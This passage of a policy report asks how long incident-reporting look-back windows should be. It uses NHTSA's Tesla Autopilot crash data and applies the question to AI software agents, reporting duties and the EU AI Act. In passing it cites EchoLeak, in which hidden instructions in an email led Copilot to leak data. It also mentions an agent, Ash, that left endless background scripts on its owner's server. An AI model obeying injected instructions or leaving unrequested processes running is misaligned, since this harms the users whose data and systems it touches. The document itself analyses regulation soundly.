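By the end, NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use at the time or beforehand. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), the closing summary, set aside 489 of them, for reasons such as missing data or another vehicle's fault. The other 467 fell into three groups:

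| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla struck something that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 |
| The car left the road in low traction, such as on a wet surface | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver had inadvertently disengaged the steering assistance | 111 |

The 111 inadvertent disengagements are the most useful for setting a window. Autopilot combines cruise control, which manages speed, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. If the driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autosteer switched off but cruise control stayed on, so the car held its speed with nobody steering. NHTSA found that drivers may have switched Autosteer off without knowing it, either by steering hard enough to cross the override threshold or by steering intermittently in a way that changed the car's heading.

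Tesla's design made the mistake easier to make. Autopilot resisted manual steering, and overcoming that resistance turned Autosteer off. The rival systems that NHTSA tested paused lane-centring while the driver steered and resumed it afterwards, so a small correction did not leave the driver in control of the steering. NHTSA concluded that the combination of inattentive drivers and the system's design was the key contributor to these crashes.

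A last-controller rule would handle such a crash badly because, according to the log, the driver overrode the steering and was in control when the car left the road. Even a regulator who looked at which systems were on at impact would find only cruise control, which by itself is a Level 1 function that the order does not cover. The crash is reportable only because of the look-back window.

NHTSA had timing data for the 55 crashes of this type in its more detailed sample, and 43 of them happened less than five seconds after the override. NHTSA did not give the timing of the other 12, so a five-second window might have missed up to 22% of the group. The sample is small and comes from one manufacturer, but it is direct evidence that a handoff can contribute to a crash more than a few seconds later.

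Investigators found a defect without having to determine Tesla's motives. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million vehicles, accepting that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was meant to strengthen driver warnings and reduce mode confusion. NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into whether the remedy had worked.

### Regaining the controls and regaining awareness

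The length of a look-back window depends partly on how long a person needs to take over, which involves two processes. *Regaining the controls* means getting hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedal. *Regaining awareness* means working out where the other vehicles are, how fast they are moving, what the car was about to do and which of its functions are still on. A driver who regains the controls quickly but is not yet aware of the traffic can steer into a lorry in the next lane.

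A takeover time measured to the first touch of the wheel or brake leaves out the time the driver needs to understand the traffic, so it gives only a minimum for the window. Suppose a driver takes two seconds to grip the wheel and another six to understand the traffic. At 65 miles per hour, the car travels 58 metres in the first two seconds and 232 metres over the full eight. A crash in the seventh second would fall outside a five-second window, although the handoff was still incomplete.

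The Autopilot crashes show how far apart the two processes can be. NHTSA examined 43 crashes with detailed logs early in its investigation, and in 37 of them the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second before the collision. These drivers needed no time to physically regain the controls. But in *An investigation into 16 Tesla ‘Autopilot’ car crashes just got more serious* (Krisher, 2022), law professor Bryant Walker Smith points out that having hands on the wheel doesn't show that a driver is able to respond. Cameras that watch the eyes are better but can also be fooled, since people can "look engaged and not be engaged".

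More time would not necessarily have helped these drivers. NHTSA could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes:

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In more than half of these crashes, an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to react. Yet in the wider set of incidents where NHTSA examined drivers' responses, 78% of drivers either didn't steer away or started less than a second before impact, and the figure for braking was similar. The drivers had stopped paying attention well before Autopilot disengaged, and the handoff did not bring their attention back in time.

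These figures show that the events explaining a crash can begin ten seconds or more before it, so a window based on how quickly a person can move their hands would start too late. The figures cannot show how long an ordinary driver needs, because they include only cases that ended in a crash and leave out drivers who recovered after three seconds.

### One, five or 30 seconds

Tesla's 2020 Impact Report said the company's safety statistics counted any crash in which Autopilot had deactivated within the previous five seconds. Tesla applies the same period to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its more capable Level 2 system. *New Tesla FSD safety data*, a critical review by the automated-vehicle safety specialist Koopman, quotes Tesla's explanation that drivers need time to recognise hazards and take control. *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* quotes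 the company as saying that the rule also captures cases where "the system aborts on its own shortly before impact".

Tesla and NHTSA thus give nearly the same reason for using windows that differ in length by a factor of six. The table compares both with a one-second window and with no window.

| Window | Distance at 65 mph | Lorry crash, with control given up at 0.8 seconds | The 55 steering-override crashes |
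|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 metres | Missed | Missed |
| 1 second | 29 metres | Covered | Unknown |
| 5 seconds | 145 metres | Covered | At least 43 covered |
| 30 seconds | 872 metres | Covered | At least 43 covered, probably more |

One second is too short even for the crashes that made the issue famous. The average shutdown in those crashes came just under a second before impact, so several may have come earlier than that. Five seconds would cover nearly all last-moment shutdowns, but a car may already have detected the obstacle from 145 metres away, the distance it travels in that time. If a system gave up control six seconds before impact, with a stopped lorry in view and an inattentive driver at the wheel, the crash would not be reportable.

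At 872 metres, by contrast, the car's sensors are unlikely to have detected the lorry. A manufacturer trying to keep crashes out of the record would have to switch its system off before it could know that a crash was coming, which in practice means switching it off all the time. NHTSA has not made this argument, but it is the best one for a window much longer than any plausible takeover time.

A shorter window can still be right for a different purpose. Tesla uses a five-second window to calculate a crash rate, dividing crashes by the miles driven with the system on. With a 30-second window, the rate would include some crashes from ordinary manual driving but none of the manual miles, making the system look worse than it is. Under its order, NHTSA collects individual cases for investigators to examine, so a few irrelevant cases matter much less than they would in a rate. Koopman credits Tesla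 with counting crashes regardless of blame, although he finds many other faults in its comparison.

Regulators elsewhere have also chosen five seconds. UN Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to notify the authorities of a "safety-critical occurrence" if the system was on at the time, or "had been switched to 'on' mode within the last 5 seconds". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most carmakers selling in the United States, described the regulation as the European standard and urged NHTSA to adopt the same period.

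The wording is ambiguous in two ways that drafters of similar rules would want to avoid. The Alliance reads it as covering any system that was engaged in the last five seconds. Read literally, it could instead cover only a system that was switched on during those five seconds, which would exclude one that had been on for an hour and then shut down two seconds before impact. It is also unclear whether a system in standby counts as "on". NHTSA's phrase "engaged at any time during the period" avoids the first problem, and its 2023 definition deals with much of the second.

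### Does the window catch too much?

The 30-second window can include crashes that the automation did not cause. Suppose a driver switches the system off at the edge of a town, drives on at 25 miles per hour, makes two turns and then runs a red light 28 seconds later. The car has covered about 310 metres, and the driver has made several decisions unaided. The automation almost certainly had nothing to do with the collision, yet the company must report it if an air bag deploys. A fixed period is cruder in town than on a motorway, because a driver in town meets a new situation every few seconds.

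Companies have made a broader version of this complaint about the whole order. Marsh (2026), chief executive of Robo Shepherd, objected in *Proposal to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* that the definition of "crash" includes many events that manufacturers cannot influence. In 2021 a trade association for makers of uncrewed vehicles proposed that companies label each crash as preventable or not preventable, and that NHTSA leave the non-preventable ones out of its published totals. NHTSA rejected the idea as "contrary to the nature and purpose of the General Order".

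The rejection was right, because a "not preventable" label would let companies' own judgments shape crash reporting, as Waymo's simulations did with disengagement reporting in California. The order only sets which crashes companies must report to NHTSA. The agency works out afterwards what happened, and a company that thinks its system was irrelevant can explain why in the report's narrative section.

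The Autopilot investigation gives a rough idea of how many reported crashes turn out to be irrelevant. For the last year of its review, NHTSA used 510 Tesla crashes gathered through the order. It attributed 82 (16%) to another vehicle and set aside 50 (10%) because they were unrelated or Autopilot was not fully engaged. Another 65 lacked enough information to judge. It kept 216 (42%) in the three groups that led to the recall.

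A shorter window would not remove most of the irrelevant cases. If another driver rear-ends a Tesla on Autopilot, the system is on at impact, so the crash is reportable even with no look-back window. The 50 unrelated or not fully engaged cases most closely match what critics of the 30-second window describe, but even these may include crashes that a five-second rule would have caught. Settling the matter would require the number of crashes in which automation went off between five and 30 seconds before impact, which NHTSA did not give in either of its replies to requests for a shorter window.

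An unnecessary report costs little. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) estimates that each one takes two hours of staff time, or about $253. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation considers the agency's estimates too low, because carmakers must review every crash they hear about to decide whether it is reportable. That is a fair objection to the order but a weak argument against a 30-second window, because someone has to check the car's data to find out when the system was last on even if the limit is five seconds.

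NHTSA now has a better way to reduce irrelevant reports: it excludes crashes by their observable features. Since 2025, companies generally do not have to report a minor crash involving an automated driving system if another vehicle hit the automated car and the damage is likely to stay below $1,000. It is usually clear from the scene which vehicle hit the other, so the company does not have to decide who was at fault. The exclusion can miss crashes that the automated car caused, such as when it stops abruptly and is hit from behind. NHTSA accepts that automation can contribute to a crash even when the car is stationary, and it still requires a report if the crash is serious.

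The Alliance's most far-reaching request was to end reporting for Level 2 systems, arguing that the driver must stay attentive and in control. This is another form of the last-controller rule, because it uses the driver's formal responsibility as a reason to collect no information about the system. The Alliance argued that NHTSA would still have consumer complaints and the older reports that manufacturers file about deaths, injuries and claims. The Autopilot case suggests that those sources might have revealed little. Of the 467 crashes NHTSA kept, 12 appeared in consumer complaints and 10 in the older death and injury reports, while 421 came from reports under the order or from the press.

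## Setting the look-back window for software agents

A window measured in seconds suits a car because an automated system's influence on the car's movement fades quickly. Thirty seconds after a driver takes over, the car's speed, lane and direction are mostly the driver's own doing. A software agent's influence may not fade at all. If an agent gives a contractor's account access to the payroll system, the permission remains until somebody removes it, and an intruder who steals the contractor's password six weeks later can use that access. The delay between an agent's action and an incident depends on when whatever the agent changed is next used. Code may run only at the end of the month, and an altered customer record may go unopened until a claim arrives.

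A 30-second window like NHTSA's would therefore exclude the database case, in which the employee ran the agent's faulty script an hour after the session ended. The obvious fix is a longer window, and the time that agents spend working alone seems like a guide to how long it should be.

### How long agents work unattended

The best-known figures come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically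 several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. For example, if an agent worked five times as fast as a person, it would finish a 27-hour task in under five and a half hours.

The horizons are also imprecise and vary by type of work. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found the doubling time robust, but a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In January, METR (2026) put horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. A window tied to the time horizon would need rewriting several times a year. It would also track how hard agents' tasks are, which is a poor guide to how long their mistakes take to cause damage.

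Logs from everyday use measure running time directly. Anthropic timed turns in Claude Code, from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.5 million sessions of GitHub Copilot's coding agent from one week in June. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues) collected 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex for their own work.

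| Logs | Typical unattended stretch | Long stretches |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Anthropic | 45 seconds (median) | Longest 1 in 1,000: over 45 minutes at the January 2026 peak |
| GitHub Copilot, Liu and colleagues | 63 seconds (median), 6.6 minutes (mean) | Longest 1 in 10: over 6.5 minutes |
| Claude Code and Codex, Zhu and colleagues | 4.3 minutes (mean) | Longest 1 in 10: over 6.4 minutes |

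Heavy users are far above these averages. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of Codex, found that the median OpenAI employee ran the agent for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. Employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work a day, which requires several agents at once. The longest single runs are mostly experiments. In *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, Choi (2026) had the agent work for about 25 hours without interruption to build a design tool from an empty folder. By contrast, the developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) usually gave agents small tasks on production software, lasting from a few dozen seconds to a minute.

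People often intervene in long agent tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that over half of its researchers' successful agent tasks needed at least one intervention when the work would take a person four to eight hours. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents finished 46% without help.

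A drafter needs to know the delay between an agent's action and any resulting harm, but none of these studies measured it. The agent's running time is a poor substitute, since 45 seconds is long enough to grant the payroll permission.

### Four ways to draw the window

**A fixed clock window** makes an incident reportable if the agent acted within a set time before the harm. It covers fast damage, such as an agent deleting live files or paying an invoice twice, but misses slow damage, including the database case. Applying it requires only two timestamps, with no judgment about cause. The drafter must also define whether "acted" means taking an action or just having a session open. Liu and colleagues found that the user's idle time typically made up about 80% of Copilot sessions with more than one turn, so an open session is a much looser test.

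**A count of the agent's last actions** can define the window instead of a number of minutes. An incident might be reportable if one of the agent's last 60 actions touched the system where the harm appeared. The count stops when the agent stops, so this design covers the database case even if the employee goes home for the weekend before running the script.

The weakness of a 60-action window is that a busy agent uses it up quickly. Copilot's agent averages 7.6 tool calls a turn, so 60 actions cover about eight turns. In the 9% of turns where tools fail and the agent keeps retrying, the median is 34 batches of tool calls, so two such turns would exhaust the count. An agent whose tools keep failing would therefore push its earlier mistakes out of the window fastest. Actions also differ in size, since one command can delete one file or ten thousand. A vendor could also shorten the window by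 splitting each edit into ten actions.

A look-back rule would best serve its purpose if the window lasted until a person had a realistic chance to notice, understand and reverse the agent's work. This is like waiting for a driver to regain awareness as well as the controls. The window would stay open over a weekend when nobody was at work, and it would not close just because somebody clicked "approve".

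It is hard to decide when the window should close. Accepting the finished work may mean as little as clicking "approve". Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 agent-written changes that established software projects had accepted in May and June 2026, and 44.3% had no human reviewer on GitHub. The median time from proposal to acceptance was 11 minutes for Codex and 25 for Claude Code. The sample is small, and some people may have checked the work elsewhere. But if acceptance does not close the window, someone, probably the company, has to judge what a reasonable person would have spotted. In the database case, the company could argue that the employee had an hour to read the script. Whether anyone outside hears of the incident would then depend on the last-controller rule.

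The word "reverse" causes a smaller problem. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions through its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nobody gets a chance to reverse these, so the window would never close. What a person could realistically have done matters for attribution after the report is filed, but it is a poor test of whether to file one.

**A causal-link rule** has no time limit. An incident is reportable whenever the harm came about through something the agent created or changed. The rule covers the payroll permission after six weeks and the deletion script after an hour. It also covers the endless background scripts that the agent Ash left on its owner's server, however long they take to fill the disk.

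"Created or changed" has to include information that the agent sent. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email extract confidential data without the user doing anything. A thief could use such data months later, even though no file in the company's systems had changed. The link still misses harm that leaves nothing behind, as when an agent sends so many requests that a server crashes, or when it fails to raise an alarm. The main burden is the work of tracing each harm backwards.

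### Why lengthening the clock fails

A longer clock window covers more delayed harm, but it also covers more incidents that merely happened while the agent was busy. A short formula shows how fast the second group grows. Suppose an agent acts at random moments, *r* times an hour on average, and an unrelated incident occurs. In the *W* hours before the incident, the expected number of agent actions is *rW*. The chance that there were none is exp(−*rW*), so the share of unrelated incidents that fall within the window of some action is:

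1 − exp(−*rW*)

At six actions an hour, a 30-second window gives *rW* = 6 × 1/120 = 0.05, and about 5% of unrelated incidents become reportable. A one-hour window gives *rW* = 6, which raises the share to 99.8%.

Working agents act much more often than six times an hour. Liu and colleagues report averages of 7.6 tool calls and 396 seconds per turn, which works out to about 69 calls an hour while the agent is running.

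| Window | Unrelated incidents covered at 6 actions an hour | At 69 actions an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.8% | 9% |
| 30 seconds | 5% | 44% |
| 5 minutes | 39% | 99.7% |
| 1 hour | 99.8% | Practically 100% |

Many of those tool calls only read files, so the rate would be lower under a rule that counted only actions that change something. The formula also overstates the problem for one agent with one user, because real work comes in bursts. If an agent runs only between nine and eleven in the morning, a one-hour look-back from a failure at midnight cannot include any of its actions.

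The more agents a company runs, the more unrelated incidents fall within the look-back window. If a company has 100 agents, each acting six times an hour, they take 600 actions an hour, and 99.3% of unrelated incidents follow some agent's action within 30 seconds. NHTSA's rule avoids this problem because it counts only the system in the vehicle involved in the crash. A time window for software similarly needs to count only agents acting on the affected system.

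### A worked example with 100 incidents

In this invented example, a company with one agent has 100 incidents in a year. The agent contributed to 40 of them, after delays ranging from seconds to weeks, and played no part in the other 60. It acts six times an hour, day and night, so its last 60 actions go back about ten hours.

The table first shows how many incidents each design covers because of the action that contributed to the harm. The "coincidence" row shows how many become reportable only because of other agent activity.

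| Delay before harm | Incidents | 30-second clock | One-hour clock | Last 60 actions | Chance to notice and reverse | Causal link | 30-second clock or causal link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 30 seconds to 1 hour | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 to 10 hours | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 hours to 1 week | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
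| Over 1 week | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| **Covered, of 40** | **40** | **8** | **18** | **26** | **28** | **33** | **35** |
| Coincidence | | 4 | 82 | 15 | 18 | 5 | 8 |
| **Total reports** | | **12** | **100** | **41** | **46** | **38** | **43** |

By the formula, coincidences make up 4.9% of the remaining 92 incidents for the first clock and 99.8% of the remaining 82 for the second. The other designs need assumptions. We assume that the agent had recently worked on the affected system in a fifth of the incidents that the action count would otherwise miss, and that its work on that system was still awaiting proper review in a quarter of those that the review window would otherwise miss. We also assume that in five cases, harm passed through something that the agent had changed harmlessly. The causal link misses two fast incidents in which the agent overwhelmed a server, and five slower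 ones in which missing records hid the connection.

Extending the window from 30 seconds to an hour adds 88 reports, only ten of which are triggered by the action that contributed to the incident. At an hour, every incident is reportable, so the window no longer excludes any. The reports would include all 40 incidents to which the agent contributed, but 22 of those would be reported because of the wrong action.

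The causal link's good result depends heavily on records. If the company could trace only half of the 32 incidents with delays over 30 seconds, the combined design would cover 24 of the 40, two fewer than the action count would cover. The ranking also depends on the mix of delays. If nearly all harm from agents arrived within seconds, the short clock would do almost as well as the combined design and be much simpler to run.

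### Combining a short clock with an unlimited causal link

Under the combined design, an incident is reportable if an agent acted on the affected system in the 30 seconds before the harm, or if the harm occurred through something an agent had created or changed at any earlier time. The time window covers harm that leaves no trace, and a company can apply it before investigating. The 30-second figure is borrowed, and no data on agents supports it over 10 or 60 seconds.

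A rule can require a causal link between an agent and the harm without requiring a finding of fault. This answers the most serious objection, that a causal link sounds like a finding about cause, which is the weakness of California's system-failure trigger. A company can establish from its records whether an agent wrote the script that deleted the data, but whether the script malfunctioned, or a careful employee would have caught it, is a matter of opinion that the rule can leave to the report's narrative. The company would start from the harm, list the commands, records, permissions and messages that led to it, and check whether an agent was involved in any of them.

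"Had a hand in" is a safer test than "last changed". If an employee renames one column in the agent's script before running it, the employee becomes the script's last editor, so a test based on the last edit would amount to applying the last-controller rule to each file.

Somebody still has to use discretion in deciding how far back to trace, and they will be more tempted to stop early if reports lead to penalties. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that reporting systems seldom serve both learning and accountability, since the two goals often call for opposite designs. Using a causal link to set the window is easier to defend in a system built for learning, because a company there loses little by tracing one step further.

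The second difficulty is that the records may be gone. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers the option of having nothing stored. A 30-day log would no longer cover the agent's action when the payroll intrusion happened six weeks later. The link may still be traceable, because the changed item often has its own record, such as a version history or a database's list of who altered each entry. But a company that kept neither kind of record would find no links and file no reports. To avoid rewarding this, the rule could presume a link whenever an agent had permission to change the affected item and no record shows who changed it.

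The last objection is that agents will soon have touched almost all software, so an unlimited link will make every software failure reportable. Agents are indeed doing more of the work, and by mid-August 2026 those in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day worked by a person. A narrow link delays the problem, because an agent's edit to a program counts only if the harm passed through that edit, but it does not prevent the problem, since an agent may eventually write the whole program.

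NHTSA's 30-second window already excludes hardly any driverless-car crashes, because the automated system is on for practically the whole trip. The order keeps the number of reports manageable by listing which outcomes must be reported. A rule for software agents could do the same once requiring a link to an agent no longer excludes many incidents. Stating only that an agent was involved would then be nearly useless, so each report would have to identify the particular change that led to the harm and the date the agent made it. The regulator could also use those dates to find the distribution of delays between change and harm, which had to be invented for the worked example, and to decide whether to keep, change or drop the 30-second window.

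## Deciding who must report and how soon

A trigger and a look-back window determine which incidents are reportable. An organisation with a legal duty to report them is a *reporting entity*, the time it has to file is the *filing deadline*, and the information that starts that period is *notice*. Evidence from driving suggests that waiting for notice delays reports much more than filing deadlines do, although companies and regulators argue mostly about deadlines.

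### Who reports crashes, and when

NHTSA's Standing General Order binds only the companies that the agency names and serves with a copy. There were 106 in May 2026, and NHTSA expects to add about four a year. They include carmakers such as Ford, suppliers of automation such as Bosch, Nvidia and Mobileye, and operators of automated vehicles. Drivers have no duty under the order. Companies can tell from the list whether the order applies to them, but a list only works where the regulator can find everyone who should report.

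A company has notice when it receives information, from any source and in any form, alleging facts that would make a crash reportable. A newspaper article, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit is enough, even if the company hasn't verified it. NHTSA counts allegations because it wants reports while the evidence is fresh. A company can also receive notice of different facts about the same crash at different times. If it hears of a minor collision on Monday and learns on Friday that a passenger went to hospital, it has notice of the hospital visit from Friday.

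The order then sets two deadlines:

- **Five calendar days** for the most serious crashes, such as those involving a death, a hospital visit or an air bag.
- **The 15th of the following month** for less serious crashes of automated driving systems. Notice on 1 March gives a company 45 days, and notice on 31 March gives it 15.

A company that lacks some of the facts must file what it has. If important details of a serious crash change, it must file an update by the 15th of the following month. NHTSA expects updates to 9% of reports on driver-assistance systems and 4% of those on automated driving systems, which tend to record more data.

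Until June 2025, companies had one day to report a death, a hospital visit or a crash involving a vulnerable road user. NHTSA dropped that deadline because it forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, and the agency's follow-up often began several days later. Most companies also contacted the agency directly about the most noteworthy crashes. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation has since asked for five business days, which would move the deadline for a Friday notice from Wednesday to the following Friday. NHTSA refused, pointing out that companies can file early and add details later.

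### One crash, one report

A single crash may involve the maker of the car, the developer of its software and the operator of the fleet. Before 2025, NHTSA expected a report from each of them. The agency now usually accepts one, because it found that duplicates added little and sometimes looked like separate crashes. Some duplicates remain, and NHTSA warns that its charts may count a crash twice when the reports contain too little information to match them.

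A company must still file, however, if it has "materially different information". This exception is hard to apply after a handoff. Suppose an automated test car crashes just after its safety operator takes the wheel. The fleet company reports that its employee was driving. The software developer's logs show that the system signaled for help only a second before impact. The developer should file too, but it can tell that its information differs only if it knows what the fleet company wrote.

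The order doesn't require the first company to send the others a copy. NHTSA updates its public data monthly, and a company can ask the agency to withhold the narrative as confidential. The developer may therefore be unable to make the comparison within five days unless the fleet company cooperates. If the developer assumes the first report is complete, the only account on file follows the last-controller rule.

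There is also a risk that nobody files. The order makes each company responsible for reporting a crash or "ensuring that another appropriate reporting entity has reported" it, so a company that wrongly assumes another has filed is in breach. But the order does not specify how to confirm that another company has filed. NHTSA gives every report an identification number and encourages companies to cite it when they file about the same crash. Requiring a company to obtain that number before relying on another company's report would largely prevent this.

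Since 2025, NHTSA has also no longer required a monthly statement from companies with nothing to report, so a company that files nothing may have had no reportable crashes, left a crash for a partner to report, or never heard about one.

### How Ford learned of two fatal crashes

Two crashes in early 2024 show how long a company can go without being notified of a crash. Both involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads. On 24 February, one hit a stationary Honda on a motorway in San Antonio at about 75 miles per hour and killed the Honda's driver. On 3 March, another hit a stopped car in Philadelphia at about 72 miles per hour, pushing it into a second car and killing two people.

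According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when NTSB investigators contacted the company. Ford then informed NHTSA, as the order required.

The Philadelphia driver had told police at the scene that her car was in "auto drive" mode. That allegation would have given Ford notice if it had reached the company, but the order does not require police to pass it on. The car had automatically called the emergency services and sent crash data to Ford, but the data did not include whether BlueCruise was on, because Ford had not designed the system to send that.

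Ford also collected driving data from both cars, but it did so to study how its systems performed. One programme recorded whether BlueCruise was active and another recorded alerts to the driver. Neither transmitted whether an air bag had deployed, which would have been the clearest sign of a reportable crash.

Notice came two weeks after the crash in one case and a month after in the other. The reporting deadline, counted from notice, was one day at the time and would be five now. A phone call from the Philadelphia police would have changed the total delay far more than moving the deadline from one day to five, or from calendar days to business days.

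### Companies that collect more data report more crashes

Ford usually depends on people to tell it about crashes. At least 92% of the incidents it hears of come through its insurance service. Of the 35 crashes it reported under the order's Level 2 rules up to December 2025, drivers or their representatives were the source for 16. Data sent by the car was the recorded source for two, and the driver had reported one of those, according to its description.

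Tesla gets crash data directly from its cars, and its totals are very different:

| Company | Level 2 incidents reported, July 2021 to December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Tesla | 2,439 |
| The next two carmakers | 99 and 60 |
| Eight other carmakers | 10 to 31 each |
| Nine other carmakers | Fewer than 10 each |

Ford is among the eight because the NTSB took these totals from NHTSA's website, which showed 31 Ford reports, while the archived data has 35. Tesla accounts for about 85% of all the reports. That share may partly reflect how Tesla learns of crashes, since it listed data sent by the car as the source of 83% of its reports. The share alone therefore doesn't show that Tesla's cars are far more dangerous or that their drivers use the automation far more.

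Subtracting those leaves about 415, still four times as many as any other carmaker reported in total. So data collection probably explains much of the difference but not all of it. The NTSB concluded that companies were likely underreporting Level 2 crashes, because more than half of new 2023 cars from nine other large carmakers could steer and control speed at the same time.

The order thus rewards companies for knowing less about crashes. A carmaker that receives no crash data can comply fully while filing only a few reports, so it looks safer in the published totals than one that invests in finding crashes and has to report more of them.

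Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* proposes that any manufacturer technically able to receive data from its vehicles or monitor their performance should have a duty to identify and report incidents. Ford would then have had to look for crashes in the data it was already collecting. But a company could escape the duty by building cars that send no data. The NTSB avoids this problem by recommending that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturer automatically of any reportable crash. This requirement would take years to reach the whole fleet because it covers only new cars.

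The Alliance, the carmakers' trade association, argued the opposite case, though not in reply to Consumer Reports' proposal, since both commented on the same day. It said the definition of notice is already too broad, because first accounts are often ambiguous and its members must keep monitoring each crash in case new facts make it reportable. It cited an average of about 18,000 injury, death and property-damage claims and notices a year under NHTSA's older reporting rules.

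That burden is real, but much of it comes from sorting through insurance claims and complaints. An automatic message that an air bag deployed and that the automation was on 12 seconds earlier would answer the main questions at once. NHTSA kept its definition, pointing out that notice can come from any source, not only vehicle data. This does not answer the objection, because a broad definition of notice has no effect on information that never reaches the company.

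### Five parties, each with a reason to wait

AI agents have a worse version of Ford's problem, because more organisations are involved and each sees less. In the invented database case, suppose the employer is a retailer that bought the agent from a software company, which uses another company's model. The retailer rents its database from a cloud provider.

| Party | What it can see | Why it might not report |
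|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Requests to the model, if it stores them | It did not build the agent or set the task |
| Agent builder | The session, until it ended | The session ended normally, before any harm |
| Deploying organisation (the retailer) | The missing records and the employee's command | It considers this a staff error, or a fault for its supplier to report |
| User (the employee) | The original request and the script | The employer deals with regulators, and reporting may invite blame |
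| Tool provider (the database host) | A valid command from an authorised account | Its own service worked correctly |

All of these reasons can apply to companies acting in good faith. The retailer has the best evidence of harm but may not know that the script came from an agent until somebody asks the employee. The agent builder could find the faulty line in minutes but has no reason to look. The model developer may be the only company that could notice the same mistake at forty other businesses, but it would have to hear from them first.

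Some companies fill several roles, as Anthropic does by developing both the models in Claude Code and the agent itself. This removes the gap between model developer and agent builder, but not the one between supplier and customer, where most of the evidence of harm lies. A supplier whose customers choose to have no data stored is in much the same position as a carmaker whose cars send no data.

### What AI laws require

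Current AI laws place the duty mainly on developers and suppliers. The table sets out the main rules in Europe and two American states.

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | If a person took the final step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death, or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread rights breaches | Covered, because the harm can be indirect |
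| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for infrastructure | Covered on the same reasoning |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Uncertain |
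| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours | Uncertain |

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* handles handoffs best because it covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of the listed harms. Standard Intelligence's *Serious incident reporting*, a guide for companies, gives the example of a system that misreads a medical case, after which a physician chooses the wrong treatment. The incident is reportable even though the physician made the final decision. A supplier can't avoid the duty to report merely by showing that a human was last in control.

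When a "deployer" (an organisation that uses a high-risk system) identifies a serious incident, the Act also requires it to inform the system's provider immediately, and then the authorities. The provider therefore hears from the party most likely to have seen the harm.

This reporting duty applies only to high-risk systems, a category that covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring. A coding agent that tidies a shop's customer list would not normally qualify. The shop might have to tell a data-protection authority about the lost personal data within 72 hours, but it would not have to mention that an agent was involved.

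The reporting duty in Article 73 probably has nothing to apply to before December 2027, although its official start date is still 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes an amending law of July 2026 that postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety laws. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay applies only to Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, of the Act. Article 73 is in another chapter, so its date did not change, but it depends on the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and those were postponed.

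The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template for Article 73 and took comments until 7 November 2025. Before the postponement, the law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026.

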